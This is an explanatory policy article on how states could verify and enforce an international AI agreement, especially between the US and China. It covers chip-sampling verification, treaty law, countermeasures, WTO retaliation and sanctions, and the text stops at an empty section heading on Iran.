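# Enforcing AI agreements between states: why a verifier may only be able to threaten to defect in turn

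## What does verification of an AI agreement do, and where do penalties come in?

Enforcing an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) means making the states that signed it keep it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement that limits AI development, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain and how its parties could check each other's compliance. They have written much less about what a party should do after finding a violation. A government can fine or prosecute one of its own companies for a violation, but it has no court or police force to call on when the violator is another government, and it may have no better response than to stop keeping the agreement itself.

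### What inspectors would check

Most proposals would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because more compute has generally produced more capable models. An agreement might forbid training runs above some threshold, or allow them only after safety tests. It might also require each state to declare its large data centers, so that having an undeclared one would itself be a violation. The most drastic version, a pause, would stop the largest runs for a time.

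Inspectors would enforce all of these rules by looking at chips. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022) that training a model for a good purpose and training one for a criminal purpose take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. But the hardware is hard to hide. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make the kind of chips needed for efficient training. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects how states use them.

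Shavit describes a Prover, which develops AI and wants to show that it is keeping the rules, and a Verifier, which checks. In an agreement between states, the Prover is usually a government together with the companies under its jurisdiction, and the Verifier is the other signatory or a body that acts for the signatories. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The assumption matters because a Prover that did not mind detection would break the rules openly, and no inspection scheme could stop it.

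The assumption is easy to justify when a government oversees companies within its borders, since regulators can bring civil and criminal penalties against those that break the rules. Shavit mentions no such penalties for international oversight, where governments or an international body check what happens in other countries. Instead, he cites the precedent of the START treaties, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear arms. Under them, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping the same limits.

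In his scheme for AI, software built into each chip would save fingerprints, at random moments, of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights, and would have to produce the one that matches each fingerprint. A cluster of machines that both sides trust would rerun short segments of the training to check whether the transcript is genuine, so the owner would never have to hand over its data or model. Inspectors would use a register that tracks chips from the factory onward to see which chips exist and who owns them. Without it, an owner could evade all the other checks by training on a secret stockpile of chips.

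Inspectors need not visit every chip. They need to find one that took part in a forbidden run, and the number they must draw at random follows from a short calculation. Take a run of about 10²⁵ operations, completed in 30 days. On Nvidia's H100 chip it needs some 3,800 chips. If the owner has 100,000, a chip drawn at random has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that took part for the whole month has a 95% chance of holding at least one. The chance that a single inspection exposes the run, q, is therefore about 3.6%. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must draw

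s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips in the month. For p = 90% that comes to a little over 60, and Shavit's own table gives 771 a year. The burden falls steeply as the threshold rises. The same owner would face about 24,300 inspections a year if the threshold sat at the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and about 60 a year if it sat a little above 10²⁶ operations.

Shavit chose the 90% chance of detection within 30 days of a run's end to illustrate a proposal, and nobody has measured it on a working system. It holds only for runs of at least twice the permitted size. A snapshot from below the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there, so the part of the run beyond the limit has to be long enough to leave traces of its own. Detection on this schedule can also come after the model is finished, when its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing. To catch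 a run in progress, a Verifier can sample as if the limit were a fraction of the real one, but this requires more inspections.

A government has ways of cheating that a company lacks. It could make several firms each lend a small share of their chips to one training run, or corrupt the chips' security features in the supply chain. To catch a split run, Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as a single stock. He estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He offers only partial remedies for supply-chain attacks, such as open-source security components that a suspicious state can examine for itself.

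Much of this did not exist in 2023. The most serious gap was in testing whether a transcript is authentic. The available methods were rules of thumb, and researchers had already published attacks that defeated them. By 2025 the gaps were better understood, but little had changed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed, gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that the Prover's declared uses of compute are what it claims, and that it has no undeclared uses, either in known data centers or in hidden ones.

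Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement: security features in chips, taps on the data that pass between chips, sensors such as power meters in data centers, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those people are. Some chip security features are already common because they help against ordinary hackers. Many of the other technologies still needed to be built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a Prover could probably get around the hardware methods until research has advanced substantially.

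### What follows detection

Suppose the technical problems are solved and a Verifier can catch nine out of ten large violations. It then gains both assurance and deterrence. Assurance matters to a state that is willing to hold back as long as its rival does, because it needs to know that the rival is holding back. Baker and colleagues rest much of their case for verification on this need. Deterrence works on a state that would rather cheat, but only if being caught has consequences that state wants to avoid. A 90% chance of detection deters in proportion to how bad those consequences are, so if they are mild, better sensors add little.

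Between major powers, the only penalty for a violation may be defecting in turn. In game theory terms, a state defects when it breaks the agreement's limits, openly or in secret, and the other state defects in turn when it responds by dropping the same limits. If a Verifier has no other penalty, then even when its inspectors prove that the other side has trained a forbidden model, its government can only threaten to train one too. The threat has some force because a state that prefers mutual restraint to an open race would lose by restarting the race. But carrying out the threat ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure. It is doubtful that defecting in turn is the only option, since states can also impose sanctions, use armed force, or respond in ways that fall short of leaving the agreement.

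In Shavit's paper, a transcript that fails the test on the trusted cluster leads to an investigation, and a Prover's refusal to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt. The procedure ends there, and Shavit names no penalty that one state could impose on another, in either the body or the appendices. Nor does he claim that a verifier may only be able to threaten to defect in turn. He suggests that Verifiers could use their "leverage" to bring more of a Prover's chips under monitoring, but he does not say what the leverage would be. The most concrete inducement in the paper is that Washington might be able to lift some export controls if it could verify how Chinese companies use American chips.

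Shavit calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive" because it needs the Prover's continuing consent, and he says its success depends on all parties' interest in a world where nobody breaks the rules. His START example is consistent with this. Russia opened its missile sites in return for confidence in American restraint, and getting caught cheating would presumably have put that restraint at risk. The example could be read as implying a threat to defect in turn, but Shavit does not make that point himself.

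Other work on verification also mostly leaves enforcement aside. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart surveyed mechanisms for verifying international AI agreements but put enforcement out of scope. Baker and colleagues treat verification as a precondition of enforcement, urge caution with any mechanism that could serve both purposes, and want several parties to approve an enforcement action before anyone takes it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against a race to build advanced AI, note how few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. This is a defensible division of labor, since an engineer can design a power sensor without deciding how a president should respond to its readings. But the covert adversary stays covert only because exposure would have consequences, and this literature largely leaves unspecified what those would be for a major power.

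### Where the US–China talks stand

Diplomacy has not yet produced anything for a Verifier to inspect. At a Washington summit in late September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

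Even a modest measure like an incident channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

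US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for the dialogue on November 10. In addition to the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of these measures would limit what either country may build.

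Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

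Bessent announced the most definite result on November 20. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his statement that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Sampling chips for traces of a training run would not help verify this promise, since it cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

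Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By the end of November 2026, neither government had publicly reported a separate session of the dialogue or announced a limit on training compute or data centers that the other could verify.

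## Why can a government fine a company but not another government?

A fine works on a company because the company cannot leave the legal system that imposes it without giving up its business there. States are subject only to the legal systems they agree to join, and a powerful state can refuse to obey even those. The contrast is clearest when a company and a state commit the same violation, such as an undeclared training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

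### If a company did it

The European Union's AI Act already covers this case. A developer that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of learning that it will pass them. The duty applies wherever the developer is based. The Commission alone supervises these models, through its AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model they suspect of posing a systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*.

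Once it suspects something, the Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. A company gains little by obstructing the investigation, because Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine it for withholding information, sending misleading answers or refusing access to the model, as well as for the original failure to notify. The Commission can fine a company that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

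If the company still doesn't pay, the Commission can collect through the national courts, much as an ordinary creditor would. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this for fines on persons "other than States".

The Commission's power over a company depends on the company having something in Europe to lose. A company with no European customers, offices or bank accounts could ignore the Commission, and only its own government could punish it.

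### If a state did it

Now suppose a government carried out the run in a military data center, in breach of a treaty that limits training compute. The other signatory has good evidence of the breach and wants to impose a penalty like the Commission's fine.

To fine another government, a government would need a court with jurisdiction over both. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented, either in general or in a particular treaty. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. The two could write a consent clause into an AI treaty, but each has already ignored a ruling from a tribunal that based its jurisdiction on that country's earlier consent. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law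 by arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbors, and that it owed reparations. The United States had walked out of the proceedings and paid nothing. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and called the award null and void.

The wronged state's own courts are no substitute. Under the rule of state immunity, one country's courts may not try another country for acts of government, and running a military data center is such an act. The ICJ applied the rule in 2012 even to claims by Italian victims of German war crimes. Immunity also protects most government property abroad from seizure. Property in ordinary commercial use is an exception, but a claimant normally needs a judgment before it can seize any property.

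That leaves the UN Security Council. A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Council to enforce the judgment, and the Council can also act without a judgment if it finds a threat to peace. It can order economic sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorize force. But such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from the five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member that is party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it can veto sanctions. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment. Permanent members also use the veto to protect other states, as Russia and China did in 2017 when they blocked sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and other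 states, but it can't do so against the United States or China, the two states that matter most to an AI agreement, unless the state concerned chooses not to use its veto.

States can agree to a system of fines among themselves, as EU members have done by letting the EU's Court of Justice fine their governments. In 2021 the court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day on Poland. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. This worked because Poland received more from the EU's common budget than it contributed and wanted to stay in the union. The United States and China have no common budget from which anyone could deduct a fine.

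### What the wronged state may lawfully do

International law mostly leaves enforcement to the wronged state. The most direct remedy is in Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*. It applies after a "material breach", meaning repudiation of the treaty without legal grounds or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The definition depends on how important the provision is and does not mention the size of the violation. A run above the compute limit would almost certainly qualify. Failing to declare a data center that had never hosted a large run might not, unless the negotiators had made declarations essential to the treaty.

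If the treaty has only two parties, the rule is simple. A material breach by one entitles the other to suspend the treaty or end it, in whole or in part. If it has more, there are three possibilities:

- The other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either toward the violator alone or among all of them.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
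- Any party except the violator can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last rule suits disarmament treaties, where one party's secret weapons endanger all the others, and it would suit a limit on training compute for the same reason. A country can suspend a trade treaty toward the violator alone by raising tariffs on that partner, but it cannot confine the effects of breaking a training limit in this way. If the United States answered a Chinese violation with a forbidden training run of its own, every other signatory would face the resulting model too. Article 60 also doesn't let a single party end a multilateral treaty, only suspend it, although many arms treaties contain separate withdrawal clauses.

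Suspension under Article 60 lets the wronged state defect in turn without committing a second violation. It shows third countries which side broke the agreement first, and it keeps the treaty in existence. But the wronged state gains only the freedom to do what the violator has already done. It gets no payment and no power over the violator.

The official procedure is also slow. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, the wronged state must notify the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months except in cases of "special urgency". If another party objects, the parties must seek a settlement. After 12 months without one, any party can ask for a commission of five conciliators, which can take about four months to appoint. The commission then has a year to issue a report, which is only a recommendation. These steps can take about 28 months from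 the objection, whereas the training run in the previous section's example took 30 days.

A wronged state would probably not wait so long. It could claim special urgency, and the convention also lets a state stop performing first and give notice later, in reply to a complaint. The United States and China would not have to go through the conciliation either. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law, and China joined in 1997 with a reservation against the article on settling disputes.

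While a treaty is suspended, the convention requires the parties to refrain from acts that would tend to obstruct its resumption. This requirement fits AI less well. A state that builds extra missiles during a suspension can later destroy them in front of inspectors, but a forbidden model can survive in hidden copies, so both sides could return to the old limit and still have the forbidden models.

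The law also lets a wronged state take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, short of force, meant to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The usual statement of the rules is *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has treated their rule on proportionality as a recognized principle of customary law.

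A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force while the wronged state breaks an obligation under it, or under another agreement, for a limited time and purpose. The International Law Commission's chapter *Countermeasures* gives the example of freezing another state's assets. The wronged state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate. It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the immunity of diplomats. If several measures would be effective, it should choose one it can reverse. The aim must be compliance or reparation, and the commentary explicitly rules out punishment.

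This last condition is hard to apply once a training run has finished, because there is no longer a violation to stop. The Commission foresaw this kind of problem and allows countermeasures to continue until the wrongdoer makes reparation, since otherwise a state could escape them by completing its violation. Reparation for a training run would presumably mean deleting the model, but the other side could not reliably confirm the deletion.

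A state taking countermeasures may suspend a different obligation from the one the wrongdoer broke. The Commission considered requiring the two to match but decided against it, partly because the wronged state may be unable to respond in kind. For example, a country without large data centers could hardly answer a secret training run with its own. But the Commission also observes that a response under the same or a closely related obligation is more likely to count as necessary and proportionate, which gives a cautious government a legal reason to prefer defecting in turn.

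Two cases in the commentary to *Article 51. Proportionality* indicate how far a state may go in retaliating. In the 1970s, France refused to let the American airline Pan Am change aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. Washington responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The response cost more than the original measure, but it concerned the same routes, and in 1978 an arbitration tribunal accepted it as not clearly disproportionate. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river on its own. In 1997 the ICJ held this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Both tribunals weighed the importance of the rights at stake along with the economic losses. That approach gives no obvious answer to how much extra training compute would be proportionate to a secret run.

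If a state takes countermeasures and the other side turns out to have complied all along, the state that responded has broken the law. A government can avoid this risk through retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful acts, such as withdrawing voluntary aid or refusing to sell goods it never promised to sell. These acts require no proof of a violation, but whether they can change a major power's behavior is more a practical question than a legal one.

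### Courts and collective remedies

Trade law is the best evidence against the claim that states can only retaliate. The WTO is the most likely example of a court that can punish sovereign states, because its members accept its jurisdiction in advance, its panels rule on who is right, and a losing government cannot veto what follows.

A WTO case that the loser refuses to settle ends in authorized retaliation. After a ruling, the loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply. If it fails to, and the two sides don't agree on compensation within 20 days, the winner can ask for permission to "suspend concessions", which usually means raising tariffs it had promised to keep low. The trade economist Kym Anderson explains that the members grant the request unless there is a consensus against it. The winner would have to join that consensus, so permission is practically automatic. If the loser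 objects to the amount, an arbitrator checks that it is "equivalent" to the damage. A WTO panel in 2000 called the remedy "essentially retaliatory in nature".

There is no compensation for past harm either. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this to the secretariat of the WTO's predecessor, which in the 1950s and 1960s developed a system aimed at changing a government's future conduct. Nearly every trade agreement has since copied that system.

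The dispute over subsidies to the aircraft makers Airbus and Boeing is the largest example. In October 2019, after almost 15 years of litigation, a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against European support for Airbus by up to about $7.5 billion a year. The US trade representative's office said in *U.S. Wins $7.5 Billion Award in Airbus Subsidies Case* (2019) that this was nearly twice the previous record. From October 18 the United States added tariffs of 10% on large aircraft and 25% on farm and other products, though it claimed the authority to charge 100%. In the EU's own case over Boeing, the WTO arbitrator set a limit of about $4 billion a year. Both limits came from a test used only in subsidy cases, which requires retaliation to be "commensurate" with the harm to the complaining side's industry.

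The two ceilings total about $11.5 billion, and the resulting tariffs hit the same value of trade, according to Euronews (2026). Much of the burden fell on producers of wine, cheese and tobacco, who had no part in the dispute. In June 2021 the two governments agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years, according to the US trade representative's office (2021). When the five years ran out in July 2026, the European Commission extended its own suspension on the ground that Washington had not reinstated its tariffs, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026).

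The tariffs may well have pushed both sides toward the truce, though a new US administration had also taken office that year. Neither side paid a fine. Each government pressed the other by withholding something it had promised, within a limit set by an outsider. This is milder than strictly defecting in turn, since the United States answered subsidies with tariffs and did not have to subsidize Boeing further. It also left the rest of the trade system in place. An AI agreement could use an arbitrator of this kind, but only one that takes much less than 15 years. Even the WTO's procedure has proved vulnerable to a major power. The United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, it no longer had enough members to hear cases. Losing governments could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

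Arms control offers a different model, in which the members act together. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms, the conference of all the members can restrict or suspend a state's rights under the treaty, such as its vote, if the state ignores a request to correct a violation. If serious damage to the treaty's purpose is involved, the conference may recommend collective measures. In particularly grave cases, it brings the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

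The conference can therefore make binding decisions only about a member's rights inside the organization. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's, including its vote. It can recommend measures outside the organization, such as an embargo, but each government chooses whether to follow them. Going further requires the Security Council, where the veto applies. A collective procedure can still make it easier for governments to act together, because it gives them a common finding to cite. But if the violator is the United States or China, many of the governments that receive the recommendation will depend on that country for trade or protection.

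### When a company's run counts as the state's breach

Private companies carry out most of the largest training runs, so an AI agreement would have to restrain both states and the companies within them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Existing chips would be found partly by intelligence agencies and partly by each country's own police and regulators. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each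 member to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law.

On the lower level, a government can be as strict as it wants. It can fine a company, seize its chips and imprison its managers. A government that has failed to pass the necessary laws can't use that as an excuse to its treaty partners, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from citing its domestic law to justify a breach. But its partners can't prosecute the company themselves or compel the government to do so. If the government tolerates the run, or secretly wanted it, these penalties are of no use to its partners.

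The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) collect the rules of attribution that determine whether a company's secret run puts the state itself in breach. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as an army laboratory, and for companies to which it has delegated governmental powers. It is also responsible for a private company that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Owning the company is not enough, and the standard of control is demanding. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras but did not hold it responsible for all their acts, because it had not been shown to have "effective control" of the operations in question. Under these rules, a run that a defense ministry ordered from a contractor would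 count as the state's, but a run that a company undertook for profit probably would not, even if it used chips bought with state subsidies. That could change if the government took over the finished model, since a state also becomes responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

A government can be at fault even when a training run is not attributable to it. States have a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to prevent certain harms from their territory. In the classic case, from 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Fault for a training run would similarly depend on what the government knew or should have known. A state that keeps a register of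 advanced chips and sees the power bills of its data centers could not easily claim to be unaware of a run that occupied thousands of chips for a month.

Due diligence gives both sides a way to avoid a confrontation. The wronged state can ask the other government to investigate and punish the company, and a government that does so promptly has good evidence that it was not behind the run. But a cheating government can use the same standard as cover by encouraging a company informally, leaving no written instructions, and imposing a modest fine if inspectors find out.

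Negotiators could close this gap with a clause modeled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. In an AI treaty, such a clause would make every forbidden run by a country's companies that country's breach, and nobody would have to prove who gave the order. But one company's crime could then entitle the other side to suspend the whole agreement, even if the company's government had honestly tried to prevent it.

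## Can sanctions or military force punish a state that breaks an AI agreement?

Governments punish one another without waiting for a court. They cut off trade, freeze assets and sometimes drop bombs, so a Verifier that catches a forbidden training run can threaten more than a run of its own. The effect of those threats depends mostly on which state broke the agreement. Sanctions have done great damage to North Korea and Iran, and air strikes have wrecked Iran's main nuclear sites, yet both countries keep inspectors out of their nuclear programs. The United States and China can also retaliate much more forcefully than North Korea or Iran.

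### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the best-known count of sanctions. Its third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes between the First World War and 2000. The four researchers gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. By that test, 70 episodes (34%) succeeded.

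The success rate varied with what the sanctions demanded. Sanctions that sought a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, worked about half the time. Those meant to weaken a country's military potential worked 31% of the time, and those meant to halt a military adventure 21%. A demand that a government give up an AI training program it expects to decide its military future would be one of the harder ones.

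The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of them, the target had never made the concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That left five successes, about 4% of the 115 cases.

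Elliott answered that Pape was testing a different claim. She and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions help, often alongside other pressure, while he asked whether sanctions can replace force. Pape's question is more useful for a Verifier that faces a nuclear power, since the Verifier most wants to avoid force.

Both counts may understate what a threat can do. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner pointed out that a government that would give in to sanctions does better to give in before they are imposed. The governments that end up under sanctions are then mostly the stubborn ones. His tests on American cases found that concessions came more readily at the threat stage, which is encouraging for an AI treaty because it needs its penalties mainly as threats. To study more such cases, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi assembled a dataset of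 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. But many of these are trade disputes, often between friendly governments, so they provide little evidence about a rival's military program.

Drezner also argued that rivals concede less to sanctions because they expect to clash again, and a concession today would weaken them in the next dispute. By this argument, an American president would be most willing to sanction China but would gain the least from doing so. The American economy is also less than twice as large as China's, whereas in most of the episodes that Hufbauer and his colleagues studied, the state imposing sanctions had an economy more than ten times as large as the target's.

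### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China have used economic penalties against each other for several years. In October 2022 Washington barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. When the Biden administration widened these controls in December 2024, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

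The exchange got worse in 2025. President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods and China responded with its own, and at one stage the rates were heading toward 150% (Outlook India, *US-China Trade Truce Extended*, 2026). In April China also began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in motors, missiles and aircraft. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China widened the controls in October, and Trump threatened a further tariff of 100%.

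Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. China suspended its October export controls for a year and promised general licenses for the minerals it had restricted earlier. The United States dropped the 100% tariff, halved another tariff from 20% to 10% and rolled back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). The United States kept its ban on the most advanced chips. The Straits Times judged that the Chinese controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". The episode shows that China can put enough pressure on Washington to make it withdraw part of a penalty within weeks.

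At the start of December 2026, the truce was still in place through short extensions. China had paused its wider rare-earth controls until January 10, 2027, and its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27. It kept its ordinary licensing rules and a ban on exports to American military users, as the China specialist Bonnie Glaser explained in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The United States had announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

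The American rule of November 16 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad tested the truce more directly. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100 chips, a fifth of what the example run in the first section would need. Beijing said the rule broke the two presidents' understanding but still extended the minerals pause. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry explained this patience by saying "We do have many options," as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

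Fear of those options may already have weakened American enforcement. The US Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and the Treasury secretary complained that the department had been slow to restrict the sales. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). This is one remark about a dispute inside his cabinet, but Chinese leaders would know that a president who caught China in a forbidden training run had the same reason to hesitate.

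A penalty already in force is also useless as a threat. China already can't buy the best American chips, so Washington can't deter a violation by threatening to ban their sale. The November rule further reduces Washington's leverage. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centers and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the rule cuts off most of that supply, Washington can no longer threaten to cut it off later. It could still respond to a violation by tightening other controls, or it could first relax some of these and make chip supply a treaty benefit that it can withdraw.

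A penalty also deters a state only if the state can avoid it by complying. The United States imposed the chip controls to keep its lead in AI, and would probably want to keep that lead even if China fully observed a training limit. If Chinese leaders expect the controls either way, the controls give them no reason to comply. China's mineral restrictions have a weakness too, because each one gives American companies more reason to find other suppliers.

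### North Korea

Weaker states have less to retaliate with, but North Korea had enough. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

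The Clinton administration prepared sanctions against North Korea in 1994 and considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea's conventional artillery, much of it within range of Seoul, protected it. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, according to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*. Washington instead made a deal in which North Korea stayed in the treaty and froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

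The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA reported the case to the UN Security Council in February. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, when it was too late for sanctions to prevent a bomb.

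The sanctions became severe only in 2017, when China and Russia voted for bans on North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. North Korean exports to China fell by nearly 90% in 2018. Kim Jong Un suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests that year, and at a summit with Trump in Hanoi in 2019 he offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the main sanctions. Trump refused, and North Korea later resumed its long-range missile tests. The suspension and the offer are probably the most that the sanctions achieved. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has estimated that North Korea has about 50 warheads.

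Pressure on North Korea was strongest while the United States and China were on the same side. They would also be on the same side when enforcing a joint AI agreement against a third country, so sanctions look more promising there than between the two of them. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few states that refuse to comply, but that enough untracked chips in those states could still make the regime unworkable. Years of delay, as in the North Korean case, would still be a problem because a large training run takes about a month.

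### Iran

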